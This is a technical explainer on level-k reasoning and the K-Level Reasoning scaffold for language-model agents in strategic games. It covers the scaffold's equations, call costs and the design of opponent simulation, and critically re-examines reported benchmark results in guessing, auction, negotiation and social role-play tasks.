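# Making language model agents simulate their opponents: level-k prompts and scaffolds

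## Level-k reasoning and what it means to impose it on a model

Level-k reasoning is a theory from behavioural economics of how people play games in which the best choice depends on what everyone else chooses. It assumes that players reason about one another for only a few steps. Researchers have applied it to large language models, which they now have bid, bargain and play games against one another. A model asked for a move may answer without considering its opponents. With a suitable prompt, or some code around the model, a developer can make it predict the opponents' moves first, and can set how many rounds of "what will they do, given what they expect?" it goes through before it answers.

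### Levels, anchors and best responses

The theory sorts players by a whole number, k. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and the theorist simply assumes a move for this player, the level-0 anchor. A level-1 player expects everyone else to play the anchor and picks the best response, meaning the move with the highest expected payoff given that expectation. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and best-responds to them, and so on upwards. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write the rule as

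a(k) = BR(a(k−1)),

where a(k) is the move of a level-k player and BR stands for best response. The only thing the rule needs from outside is a(0).

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to 0.8 times the average wins. People who pick at random will average about 50, so 50 is the anchor. A level-1 player picks 0.8 × 50 = 40, a level-2 player picks 0.8 × 40 = 32, and a level-3 player picks 25.6. The picks approach 0 as the level rises. Everyone picking 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, because no player gains by switching alone.

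Treating 40 as the level-1 choice is a convention. In a five-player game where the target is 0.8 times the average and the other four players all pick 50, any whole number from 21 to 49 wins, so 40 is only one of many best responses. It also misses the target slightly, because a player's own choice pulls the average down (the exact solution is about 38.1). Nagel (1995) noted this effect in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* but set it aside, since her groups were large and nobody seemed to compute it. With five players, the effect is big enough to matter when inferring a player's level from their choice.

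The anchor matters more. If the sequence started at 100, level 3 would be 51.2, close to the usual level 0 of 50. Nagel tried starting at 100 and found that it did not fit most people's choices, which is the empirical case for 50. Other games need different anchors. For an auction in which everyone pays their bid, win or lose, Zhang and Sarkar set level 0 at a bid of 0, which is what someone who considered only the cost of bidding would choose, and build the higher levels from there.

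*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) gives the best-known form of the cognitive-hierarchy model, in which a level-k player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels instead of all being at level k−1. If players average 1.5 steps of thinking, a value that fits many games, a two-step player in the 0.8 game expects 40% of the others to pick 50 and 60% to pick 40, and so picks 35.2, compared with 32 in the level-k model.

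### Reading a depth off a number

Because each level in the guessing game has its own number, the calculation also runs backwards. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, define strategic depth as

depth = log₀.₈(choice / 50).

A choice of 32 gives a level of exactly 2. A choice of 36 gives log(0.72)/log(0.8), or about 1.5, which is between the first and second levels. A choice of 60 gives −0.8, which corresponds to no level. In a game with a different multiplier, that multiplier replaces 0.8 as the base.

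The formula applies only to first-round choices. In later rounds, players start from the previous round's average instead of 50, so lower numbers don't necessarily mean deeper reasoning. In Nagel's sessions with multipliers below 1, most people lowered their numbers from round to round, but the most common depth stayed at 2 when she measured their steps from the previous round's average.

Many games do not allow this calculation. Zhang and Sarkar's example is a simplified version of a bargaining game that Zhang and colleagues also use. Two players each make one simultaneous claim on items from a shared pool, and both get nothing if the claims overlap. Whatever a level-0 player claims, a level-1 player's best response is to claim everything else. A level-2 player's best response to that is the original level-0 claim. Levels 0 and 2 therefore play identically, so an observer cannot distinguish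 them by their moves.

### How deep people go

Nagel ran ten sessions of 15 to 18 people each, with multipliers of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/3 and a prize of 20 German marks per round. In the first round of the sessions with multipliers below 1, almost half the choices were near level 1 or level 2, and nobody chose 0. Across all sessions, only 6 to 10% of choices were at level 3 or higher. Stopping early was not a big mistake, because with a multiplier of 2/3 the best choice, given what the others did, was about 25, close to level 2, and anyone who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

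*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999), a working paper later published as Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues (2002), analysed a much larger sample of about 7,900 contest entries. The contests ran in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish daily *Expansión* and the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, all with a multiplier of 2/3. Entries peaked at 33, at 22 and at the equilibrium. The researchers estimated that 11% of entrants were at level 1, 23% at level 2, 12% at level 3 and 27% at or near the equilibrium, with the remaining 27% scattered over the whole range. The mix depended heavily on who was playing. Of the game theorists and other economists they sampled, 55% chose the equilibrium, while none of the students in the laboratory did.

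This spread makes a single depth figure for a group hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues apply their formula to average choices and get 0.87 for laboratory students and 1.91 for newspaper readers. The readers' figure nearly equals the 1.89 they report for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, under their deepest setting in this game. But fewer than a quarter of the readers were at level 2. Many had picked almost at random and many others had chosen numbers at the bottom of the range, so a similar average doesn't show that a model reasons as they did.

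Even an individual's number may not show how far that person reasoned. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments from *Spektrum* entrants who had worked out the equilibrium. Only 21 of them submitted a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers because they expected others not to reason that far. The average over all 50 was 6.

Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers reported that they had first run the contest among friends, relatives or classmates. About half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, the range that contained the winning number in all three newspapers, compared with only 14% of all entrants. Under the formula, a choice in that range looks like roughly level 3, but these readers had collected evidence about how people play and acted on it. That is much closer to opponent modelling, which means predicting what a particular opponent will do from evidence about that opponent,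 and choosing accordingly. Level-k reasoning requires no such evidence, only an anchor and an assumption about how many steps ahead the others will reason.

### Depth shown, requested and enforced

When a paper reports that a language model reasons at level 2, the figure can refer to quite different things.

A model's level may be the depth it shows unprompted, when it receives only the rules and a request for a number. GPT-4's direct answers in the 0.8 game were barely below the anchor, a depth of 0.25 by the formula. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised the depth to 1.25 in tests by Zhang and colleagues, although the technique includes no instruction to consider opponents. Some depth evidently comes with reasoning of any sort, so tests of a method that adds opponents to the prompt have to measure what it contributes beyond that.

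A developer can also request a depth in words. The loosest version is Prediction Chain of Thought (PCoT), a baseline in which one prompt asks the model to predict the opponents' moves and then choose its own, without specifying how many steps of reasoning the prediction should involve. Zhang and Sarkar instead described the opponent's level to four recent models and counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly one level higher. Three of the models, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, were right in 71 to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 41 to 54%, although it was within one level of the target in more than 90%. Beyond level 4, it played one level too low.

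Sonnet computed each best response correctly but chained too few of them together. The prompt's wording also changed at about the point where the shortfall begins. For the lower levels it described how sophisticated the opponent was, and above level 4 it stated the opponent's level outright. Sonnet may have mistaken that level for its own, which would be a misreading of the prompt rather than a limit on its reasoning. In either case, prompting a model to reason to a given depth does not guarantee that it will.

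The third possibility is to enforce the depth with a scaffold, which is code that splits a decision into several language model calls and passes the output of one into the next. K-Level Reasoning (K-R), the scaffold of Zhang and colleagues, simulates each opponent in a separate call and then gives the predicted moves to a final call that chooses a move. The program sets the number of nested rounds, and the model cannot skip one, but the program does not control how the model reasons within a call. The model may ignore the predictions when it makes the final choice. The bottom-level calls are meant to simulate opponents who do not think about anyone, but they go to the same model as the other calls, and it may well reason about other players without being told to. The enforced depth is therefore a count of simulation rounds, and only the chosen move can show whether the play matches it, in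 a game where different levels lead to different moves.

### The numbering trap

K-R also numbers its levels differently from level-k theory. In the scaffold, K=1 means the model answers directly, without simulating opponents. K=2 is the first setting at which it responds to a prediction, so it roughly corresponds to the classic level 1. The same paper's strategic-depth formula starts from 0, as the theory does, so the scaffold is working as intended if K=2 produces a depth of about 1 rather than 2.

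| Classic level | Move in the 0.8 game | What the player expects of the others | Nearest K-R setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | nothing | K=1 |
| 1 | 40 | an average of 50 | K=2 |
| 2 | 32 | an average of 40 | K=3 |
| 3 | 25.6 | an average of 32 | K=4 |

The two scales match only approximately because they start from different places. Classic level 0 is a fixed assumption, here the number 50, while K=1 is in practice whatever the model answers directly. Zhang and colleagues formally define K=1 as the move with the best expected payoff given the environment alone, but in a guessing game the payoff depends entirely on the other players, so that definition doesn't pick out a particular number. A stronger model's direct answer may already be at level 1 or 2, and every higher K then builds on that answer.

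### Levels and perspectives

Another family of scaffolds uses perspectives instead of levels. Recursive contemplation (ReCon), built for the hidden-role game Avalon, has a model consider a first-order perspective (what I think others think) and a second-order perspective (what I think others think about me). These are easy to confuse with levels 1 and 2, partly because Nagel describes her players as holding first-order and second-order beliefs.

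A perspective is a belief, but a level also includes a best response to that belief. In Zhang and Sarkar's scoring, a model that expects a level-j move is playing at level j+1 if it best-responds to that move, but not if it does something unrelated. In Avalon, where players mostly talk, there is usually no single best response to compute, so a scaffold can prescribe the perspective without specifying what the model should say.

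Levels of reasoning and orders of perspective also differ in content. A level-1 player in the guessing game predicts what others will *do* without attributing any thoughts to them, so this player lacks even a first-order perspective. A level-2 player assumes that the others expect everyone, including the level-2 player, to choose at random, which is a very simple second-order perspective. In Avalon, the relevant thoughts are about who is lying, and they depend on what each person has said and seen, so they can't be derived from a level-0 anchor.

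Both families are nonetheless meant to improve a model's play in the same way, by having it work out the other side's view before it acts. A higher score does not show that this caused the improvement, because scaffolds also use more computation than a direct question and word the question differently. In many of these experiments, the same model plays both sides, so the simulated opponent is nearly a copy of the real one, and the model's predictions can be correct even if it cannot model a player unlike itself. For each scaffold, we therefore need to find out how much it improves play, over which baselines, and whether the improvement comes from modelling the opponent.

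## Simulating each opponent in a separate model call

Zhang and colleagues released K-Level Reasoning as a preprint in 2024 and presented a fuller version in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The preprint's formulas leave out the players' past moves, so the 2025 version is the better guide for building the scaffold.

### The equations and the algorithm

Call the player who has to move i, and any one of the opponents j. The scaffold needs the current state of the game, E, and a public history for each player. Player j's history, H(j), lists the state in every earlier round together with the move j made in it. The program first anticipates the opponents' moves:

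â(j, 1) = LLM(E, H(j))

â(j, m) = LLM(E, H(j), â(−j, m−1)) for m > 1

LLM stands for one call to the model, the hat marks a prediction, m is the level at which the program simulates the opponent, and −j means everyone except j. The player then decides at the chosen depth K:

a(i, K) = LLM(E, H(i), â(−i, K−1))

"Everyone except j" includes player i. If the program is playing for Alex and simulates Bob at level 2, it gives the simulated Bob a predicted move for Alex, which represents what Bob expects Alex to do.

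Algorithm 1 in the paper turns these equations into one recursive function. In Python-like notation it comes to this:

```
def move(i, k):
    if k == 1:
        return ask(state, history[i])
    predicted = {j: move(j, k - 1) for j in players if j != i}
    return ask(state, history[i], predicted)
```

Each `ask` opens a new session with the model, sends a prompt and returns a move. At K=2, the default in the experiments, a round goes as follows:

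1. For each opponent, the program opens a fresh session containing the game state and that opponent's public history, and asks for a move.
2. It collects the answers and writes them into the prompt for the player's own call.
3. It asks the player's call for a move and submits that move to the game.

At K=3, before simulating Bob, the program makes extra calls to get a level-1 move from each of Bob's four opponents, including Alex, and adds those moves to Bob's prompt. If all the level-1 calls return 50 in the 0.8 game, Bob's call should return about 40. After the program simulates Cindy, David and Eric the same way, Alex's final call should return about 32.

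The model replies in prose, so the program also has to extract the move. One of the paper's test games is a survival auction, in which five residents of a drought-stricken town bid each day for a single ration of water. For this game, Zhang and colleagues use another prompt that tells a model to read the conversation and output only the bid as a number, or 0 if the player did not bid.

The paper defines a player at K=2 or above as best-responding to the predictions, but its working equations replace that calculation with a model call. The scaffold doesn't compute payoffs, so whether the final move is a best response depends on the model's arithmetic and judgement.

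### One round worked through

The appendix shows a first round of the guessing game, with Alex as the player. The simulations predicted 50 for Bob, 57 for Cindy, 45 for David and 55 for Eric. Alex is then told that these predictions come from "another game expert" and asked which number, according to them, is most likely to be close to the target. GPT-4 averages the four numbers to get 51.75, multiplies by 0.8 to get 41.4, and concludes that Alex should choose 41 or 42.

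Like the conventional level-1 choice of 40, this answer leaves the player's own number out of the average. If Alex chooses x, the target is 0.8 × (207 + x)/5, which equals x when x is 39.4. The mistake is harmless here because a choice of 41 makes the average 49.6 and the target 39.7, and the nearest rival is David at 45. Any whole number from 32 to 44 would win the round if the predictions held. In a five-player game, the shortcut always gives a number 5% above the exact solution, which matters only if an opponent is also very close to the target.

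In the auction example, the model makes a more serious error by failing to best-respond to the predictions the scaffold gives it. The predicted bids are $30, $30, $40 and $25, and the model bids $35 "to increase my chances of winning". If the predictions are right, that bid loses to David's $40, just as a bid of 0 would, and Alex goes without water. A bid of $41 would have won.

A developer can avoid such errors by having the program compute the best response wherever the payoffs allow it, which would give 39 in the first example. The auction is harder, because a player who outbids everyone today has less money for the remaining days, and the program would need a way to value that money. A conversation has no payoff formula, so the developer has to rely on the model.

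Attributing the predictions to an expert probably affects the answer too. Nothing in the final call indicates that the numbers came from another copy of the same model, and the question presents them as given. This makes the model less likely to ignore a good prediction, but also less likely to question a bad one. A neutral label and an invitation to check the numbers against the history would make the model more likely to overrule the simulations, whether or not they were right.

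### Predicting and deciding in one call

The PCoT prompt lists the players' choices from earlier rounds and gives the model a form to fill in. Under "Predict", the model writes each player's next choice, the resulting average and the target. Under "Answer", it writes its own number.

In the paper's example, Alex and the other four players chose 50, 47, 50, 45 and 50 in the first round. The model predicts that all four opponents will repeat their choices, calculates an average of 48 and a target of 38.4, and answers 39. But the game announces the target after every round, so the players knew that it had been 38.7 and that they had all guessed too high. They would probably choose lower numbers next. One example doesn't show how often PCoT copies the last round, but the prompt's instruction to base predictions on previous choices encourages it.

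PCoT and K-R therefore differ in more than the number of calls. K-R's final prompt attributes the predictions to someone else, words the question differently and has no form to fill in. Any of these differences could explain why K-R outscores PCoT in most of the paper's comparisons.

### How many calls it takes

With five players, each simulated player at level 2 or above has four opponents to simulate. Plain recursion therefore takes 1 + 4 + 16 + … calls, with K terms in the sum. Most of these calls are duplicates. At K=3, the program requests Alex's level-1 move four times with the same prompt, once for each opponent's simulation. If it stores the result for each combination of player and level, it needs only five level-1 calls, four level-2 calls and one level-3 call.

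| K | Calls per round, plain recursion | Calls per round, stored results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 21 | 10 |
| 4 | 85 | 15 |

With three or more players, a program that stores results makes n(K−1) calls, where n is the number of players and K is at least 2. With two players, plain recursion makes only K calls, and storing results doesn't reduce that number. The program has to clear the stored results after each round, because the state and the histories change.

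Zhang and colleagues state that the computation K-R requires grows linearly with the number of opponents and the number of rounds. The number of calls does grow this way at K=2. At K=3, however, plain recursion makes it grow with the square of the number of opponents, so ten players need 91 calls per round, or 20 if results are stored and reused. If each prompt includes the full history, prompts also get longer over time, so the total input grows faster than the number of rounds. Waiting time is less of a problem because calls at the same level are independent and can run in parallel.

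The drawback of storing is that one unusual answer can affect every simulated opponent. The experiments ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In plain recursion, the simulated Bob, Cindy, David and Eric each get a separate draw of what Alex will do, and an unusual draw affects only one of them. With storing, they all get the same draw. A program can reduce this risk by drawing each level-1 move a few times and storing the average. With three draws at K=3, this takes 15 level-1 calls plus the same five calls above them, which is still fewer than plain recursion.

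### Separate or shared sessions

The main argument for simulating each opponent in a separate session is that it keeps the player's own thinking out of the prediction, because the model sees only what the program shows it. A model that predicts and decides in the same session may already favor a move, and may then predict opponent behavior that makes that move look good. Its prediction for one opponent can also influence its prediction for another.

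Separate calls matter most when players hold private information. In the paper's negotiation game, two agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knows only its own values for them. If a shared session contains the player's values, the simulated opponent may act as if it knew them. Separate sessions let the program withhold those values, but the paper's equations pass the same state E to every call, so the developer must decide which parts of E each simulated player may see. The player still doesn't know the opponent's values, so the simulation has to guess them or infer them from earlier offers.

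A shared session needs fewer calls and lets the model consider the opponents together, which helps if their moves are connected, for instance when two of them cooperate or one copies another. K-R at K=2 simulates each opponent separately, so it would miss such a connection unless the histories revealed it.

Zhang and colleagues compared how accurately K-R and PCoT predict. They measured the gap between the predicted and actual averages in the guessing game, and between the predicted and actual highest opposing bids in the auction. K-R's predictions in the guessing game were closer from the first round on. The difference was statistically significant against five of seven types of opponent in the guessing game but only three of seven in the auction, so the evidence for separate sessions is weaker there.

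K-R's advantage in the first round can't come from history, because none exists yet. GPT-4 chose 47.3 on average in that round when asked directly, 38.4 with K-R at K=2, and 44 with PCoT. If it multiplied its expected average by 0.8, as it does in the printed examples, its expected average was about 48 with K-R and 55 with PCoT. The K-R figure is close to GPT-4's direct answers, as one would expect, since K-R simulates opponents by asking GPT-4 directly and the opponents here are also GPT-4. A fresh session doesn't give the same advantage against people or a different model.

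### What the simulated player sees

The history H(j) pairs each of j's moves with the state in which j made it, which can make j's strategy easier to infer. For example, one of the scripted opponents in the paper's appendix chooses 40 in the first round and the previous round's target in every later one. This rule is easy to spot when the targets are listed next to the moves, but hard to see from the moves alone.

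A developer could instead show every simulated player the full record of everyone's moves. This is closer to what real players know in the guessing game, where everyone hears all the choices, the average and the target after each round. But it lengthens every prompt and can make the simulated opponent's own pattern harder to pick out from the other players' numbers. If the opponents are language models, the exact wording they receive may matter too. Losing players in this game are warned that they are "one step closer to death", so a simulation that omits the warning puts the losing player in a slightly different situation.

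An opponent's history can also conflict with the imposed level. Suppose Bob has chosen 45 in every round, and the program simulates him at level 2 with predictions that the others will average 40. His history suggests 45, but the best response to the predictions is about 32. The prompt contains both the history and the predictions, so his simulated choice depends on which the model follows. A level-1 simulation is supposed to be unstrategic, but with a history it also mostly continues the opponent's past behaviour. If the real opponent has been reasoning two steps ahead, the simulation will reproduce that. After the first few rounds, then, K no longer determines how sophisticated the simulated opponents are.

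Developers can also give the model a description of the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar tested prompts that described the opponent's level and prompts that supplied only a sample of the opponent's past actions, leaving the model to infer the level. With a description, the model doesn't have to make this inference, but whoever writes the prompt must already know the level.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, combine the two for repeated negotiations. Their simulated opponent receives the full record of earlier negotiations and must summarise the real opponent's strategy before playing the part. They prompt it to favour the outcome that is better for the player when it is unsure how the real opponent would respond. This encourages the player to try untested moves, though some turn out worse than the simulation predicted.

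### One predicted move or several

K-R uses one predicted move per opponent. Zhang and colleagues describe this move as the opponent's most likely behaviour, but a single call at a temperature of 0.7 samples a move at random and may not return the most likely one. How much information is lost by leaving out the opponent's other possible moves depends on the game.

In the guessing game it leaves out little. Only the average of the opponents' choices matters, and errors in four separate predictions partly cancel.

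The outcome of the auction depends on the highest opposing bid, which is hard to predict from each opponent's typical bid. Suppose each of four opponents independently bids $30 with probability 0.6 and $50 with probability 0.4. Each opponent's most likely bid is $30, so the scaffold may well predict four bids of $30, and the player may bid $31. But the chance that all four bid $30 is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The player loses the other 87% of the time, even though $30 was the best prediction for each opponent.

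The program can recover the missing information by asking for each move several times. Five draws per opponent at K=2 take 21 calls, the same as plain recursion at K=3, so a developer limited to a fixed number of calls may have to choose between adding another level of reasoning and getting a better estimate of the uncertainty at the current level. Asking the model to state probabilities in a single call takes fewer calls, but the developer has to trust that those probabilities are accurate.

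In a negotiation, the opponent's next reply does not show how the whole conversation will end, so Liu and colleagues simulate the rest of it. Their program generates several candidate messages, each based on a different strategy, plays out the negotiation against the simulated opponent after each one, and sends the message that leads to the highest reward. The program chooses the best response by comparing numbers instead of leaving the choice to the model's prose, and such a comparison would have caught the $35 bid.

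### The same depth for every opponent

In Algorithm 1, every opponent reasons at level K−1. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that this is a simplification and that the levels can vary in practice. Varying them takes only a small code change, since the program can call `move(j, k)` with a different k for each opponent. Using the same level for every opponent requires no knowledge about individual players, but when the players differ, as the newspaper contestants did, the level is wrong for some of them.

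To vary the depth, the program needs to estimate each opponent's level, which it can do from stored results without extra model calls. At K=3, it already has a level-1 and a level-2 prediction for each opponent. When the real moves become public, it can check which prediction was closer and use that level for that opponent in the next round. The check is only useful if the two predictions differ, and a single round is weak evidence.

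A more careful version would keep a probability for each level and update it after every move. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a statistical model of this kind, CHASE, to analyse how people and language models play against opponents of different levels. CHASE estimates the probability that the player assigns to each opponent level on each trial. The researchers also fitted simpler models in which the player sticks to a fixed strategy, and the best-fitting model differed between groups. CHASE analyses play after the fact, but a scaffold could estimate the level probabilities in a similar way during play and use them to weight each simulation.

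### Why predictions should improve, and when they may not

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect better predictions as a game goes on. They assume that opponent j follows a hidden strategy θ*, so that the probability of a move a in state E is P(a | E, θ*). The model does not know θ*, but it has j's history in its prompt. They then adopt an existing account of in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which treats it as implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, the model's prediction is an average over all the strategies j might have, weighted by how probable each one is given the history:

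P(a | E, H) = ∫ P(a | E, θ) P(θ | H) dθ

As the history grows, the weight concentrates on the true strategy θ*, and the prediction approaches P(a | E, θ*).

The argument applies to any prompt that contains the history, including PCoT's, so it gives no reason to prefer separate calls. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite it to explain why K-R predicts better than PCoT. It also can't explain K-R's advantage in the first round, when every history is empty. And it covers only the level-1 simulations, because the formula doesn't include the predicted moves that the program passes to higher levels.

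Convergence also takes data, and a ten-round game provides at most nine past moves per opponent. The authors acknowledge that real histories are finite and that in-context learning depends on the quality of the model. As support, they cite their measurements that K-R's predictions became highly accurate in the second half of the guessing game. But choices in this game tend to fall and bunch together over the rounds, which shrinks the error of almost any predictor.

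The most restrictive assumption is that the opponent's strategy stays fixed, although its moves can vary. The scripted opponent that plays the previous round's target changes its number constantly while following one rule, and so do people who keep reasoning two steps from the previous average, as Nagel's players commonly did. The assumption fails when the rule changes, as it will if the opponent is also learning about the player. When two K-R agents play each other, each faces an opponent that is learning about it.

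A long history can delay the model in recognising that an opponent has changed its rule. Suppose a model starts with even odds between two rules, and each move is three times as likely under the rule the opponent is using as under the other. After six rounds, the odds favour the correct rule by 729 to 1. If the opponent now switches to the other rule, the odds take six more rounds to return to even, and a ten-round game ends before that. A developer can reduce this delay by showing the simulated player only the last few rounds, but this discards useful evidence if the opponent has not changed.

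How often opponents change their rules depends on who they are. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) distinguishes a static level, which a player chooses once for the whole game, from a dynamic one, which the player revises between rounds. It hypothesises that language model agents keep a static level in repeated games, while people's levels are dynamic. If so, K-R's assumption is safer in the experiments, where all the opponents are language models or scripts, than it would be against people.

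Results from Liu and colleagues fit that hypothesis, but they also cast doubt on the idea that including a history in the prompt is enough. They had two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash play 20 rounds of a buyer-seller negotiation with all earlier rounds visible. In most of the 49 combinations of instructions they tried, the model earned about as much in the last five rounds as in the first five. A model might get better at predicting its opponent without using those predictions, but one that steadily learned its opponent's strategy should normally earn more.

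Liu and colleagues base their own scaffold on an older procedure called smooth fictitious play. The player counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and best-responds with some random noise added. Like K-R, this treats the opponent as if it never changed. In a game with a fixed list of moves, however, the player's average payoff still approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. The player's total shortfall against that strategy over T rounds grows no faster than √T.

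This guarantee concerns payoffs, and the player's predictions may remain poor throughout. It depends on the added noise, which keeps an opponent from exploiting the player. K-R's only equivalent to that noise is the randomness of the model's own answers. With language, the guarantee holds only approximately, since the same message rarely occurs twice and no program can search every possible reply. Even in the ideal case it needs a long game, because 1/√T is about 0.32 after ten rounds and 0.1 after a hundred.

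## How much K-Level Reasoning raised scores, and against which baselines

Zhang and colleagues tested K-R at K=2 on four tasks: the 0.8 guessing game, the water auction, the negotiation game, and SOTOPIA-hard, a set of role-played social situations that language models tend to handle badly. They used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which date from 2023 and 2024. K-R had the highest average score on every task, but its lead ranged from large to negligible.

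| Task and score | Model | K-R | Best baseline | PCoT | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, share of rounds won | GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.42 (chain of thought) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Auction, days survived out of 10 | GPT-4 | 9.01 | 7.73 (Self-Refine) | 6.17 | 6.51 |
| Negotiation, % of games won | GPT-4 | 59.1 | 54.4 (chain of thought) | 53.8 | 39.0 |
| SOTOPIA-hard, overall score | GPT-4o | 3.59 | 3.54 (chain of thought) | not tested | 3.51 |
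| SOTOPIA-hard, overall score | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.52 | 2.98 (direct prompt) | not tested | 2.98 |

### The guessing game and the auction

In these two games, one player uses the method under test, and its four opponents all use one method, which may be the same as the player's. The seven methods make 49 pairings, each tested in ten games of up to ten rounds. A method's score is its average over the seven opponent methods.

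Three of the baselines are new here. Persona prompting tells the model it is a game expert who is good at predicting other people's behaviour. Reflexion has the model summarise the lessons of each round and carry the summary into the next. Self-Refine has the model draft an answer, comment on the draft as a game expert in a separate call, and then revise it.

In the guessing game, K-R won more rounds than any other method against every type of opponent. Its win rate was on average 0.22 higher than chain of thought's. Little of that lead can come from deeper reasoning at the start, because the average first-round choices were nearly the same, 38.4 with K-R and 37.8 with chain of thought. The first round is also only a tenth of the score, so even if K-R had won every first round and chain of thought none, more than half of the lead would have come from later rounds, when players can use the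 history of earlier ones.

The auction score, measured in days survived, can range only from 4 to 10. A resident starts with 8 health points and loses 1 on the first day without water, 2 on the second, and so on. Someone who never wins an auction has 7, then 5, then 2 points, and dies on day 4. K-R's lead of 1.28 days over Self-Refine is therefore about a fifth of the range. Against opponents using chain of thought or Reflexion, K-R survived all ten days in every game, the maximum score. But Self-Refine and persona prompting both lasted longer than K-R against Self-Refine opponents, and persona prompting also lasted slightly longer against PCoT opponents.

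Plain chain of thought beat PCoT, which Zhang and colleagues call a strong baseline, in all three games where they tested both. In the auction, PCoT did worse than even the direct prompt. Asking GPT-4 to predict its opponents within a single prompt evidently helped little. The printed auction example suggests one reason: the model predicts bids of $30, $40, $50 and $60, then bids $35, which would lose to three of them. Chain of thought is therefore a tougher baseline for K-R than PCoT, which often makes poor use of its own predictions.

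### Negotiation and SOTOPIA-hard

In the negotiation, each agent has its own private values, and the agent whose share is worth more to it wins. The score doesn't reflect the size of the win or whether another split would have been better for both sides. Zhang and colleagues report 100 games per pairing, with the agents swapping positions, and three repetitions.

K-R's average of 59.1% depends heavily on two weak opponents. It won 70.8% of games against each of the direct prompt and persona prompting, but only 54.6 to 57.0% against the four other methods. Against chain of thought, it won 55.4%. With 100 games, the standard error is about 5 points, so this result is close to what two equally good players could produce. Even with 300 games, where the standard error is about 2.9 points, it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The paper has no significance test for this task.

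The number of games behind each percentage is also unclear. Chain of thought scored 61.34% against the direct prompt, which cannot be a share of exactly 100 or 300 games but does match 73 out of 119. Perhaps the researchers left out games that ended without an agreement, but they do not say so. The table has 49 cells but only 21 separate results, because the score for A against B is always 100 minus the score for B against A, and a method's score against itself is always 50.

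SOTOPIA-hard consists of 100 episodes in which the player talks with a GPT-4o partner. GPT-4 scores the player on seven dimensions, including whether it achieved its goal, how the relationship fared and whether it broke social rules. When GPT-4o was also the player, K-R's overall score of 3.59 was not significantly different from the 3.54 for chain of thought. Chain of thought scored slightly higher on achieving the goal, with 6.60 out of 10 against 6.47 for K-R.

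Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge, GPT-4, may favour text by GPT-4-based agents. But that would raise the scores of all the GPT-4o players, and would not by itself hide differences between them. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4o had less to gain, since it lost almost no points for breaking social rules or leaking secrets even with a direct prompt.

Llama had room to improve, and K-R raised its score from 2.98 to 3.52, matching GPT-4o's score with the direct prompt. Just over half of the gain came from better relationship and goal scores, and another quarter came from the two penalties falling to zero. This is some of the better evidence for the scaffold, because Llama faced a partner that was not a copy of itself, and because Self-Refine, the other method with extra calls, lowered Llama's score to 2.73. But PCoT is missing from the comparison. The appendix also prints no prompts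 for either conversational task, so it is unclear what the simulated partner predicted or how the player's prompt presented the prediction.

### What counts as chance

In this five-player guessing game, a player no better than the rest would win more than the 20% of rounds expected with one winner per round, because every player tied for closest counts as a winner. Language models often tie by choosing the same round numbers. In the paper's example, four of the five players choose 45, and all four win. A round has no winner only if all five choose the same number.

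A better benchmark in the table is the score of a player who uses the same method as its four opponents. All five players are then equally good, so each player's expected win rate is the average number of winners divided by five. The rate was 0.54 for PCoT, which implies about 2.7 winners per round, and 0.23 for Self-Refine, which means ties were rare.

| Method of the four opponents | Player uses the same method | Player uses chain of thought | Player uses K-R |
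|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Chain of thought | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Persona prompting | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reflexion | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Self-Refine | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| PCoT | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| K-R | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Chain of thought's win rate of 0.44 against PCoT opponents is below the benchmark, while K-R's similar rate of 0.46 against persona prompting is well above it. Switching from the opponents' own method to K-R raised the player's win rate by between 0.17 and 0.39, depending on the opponents, so K-R's advantage holds by this measure too. Splitting each win among the tied players would avoid the problem and put chance at 0.2, or slightly lower if rounds in which all five tie still count for nobody.

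### How certain the averages are

Each cell in the guessing-game table covers 100 rounds, but these are not 100 independent observations. The same five players meet for ten rounds and see the same history. A player who has worked out how quickly the numbers are falling will probably win several rounds in a row. The effective number of observations is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of rounds, m is the number of rounds per game and ρ is the correlation between rounds of the same game. The paper does not report ρ. If it were 0, a win rate of 0.5 in one cell would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10. If it were 0.2, the 100 rounds would be worth 36, and the margin would be ±0.16. If every game were either won throughout or lost throughout, the margin would be ±0.31.

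Differences between single cells are therefore often too small to interpret, but the overall lead is more reliable because each method's average covers 70 games. Even if each game counted as one observation, the standard error of the difference between K-R and chain of thought would be about 0.08, and K-R's lead of 0.22 is 2.7 times that.

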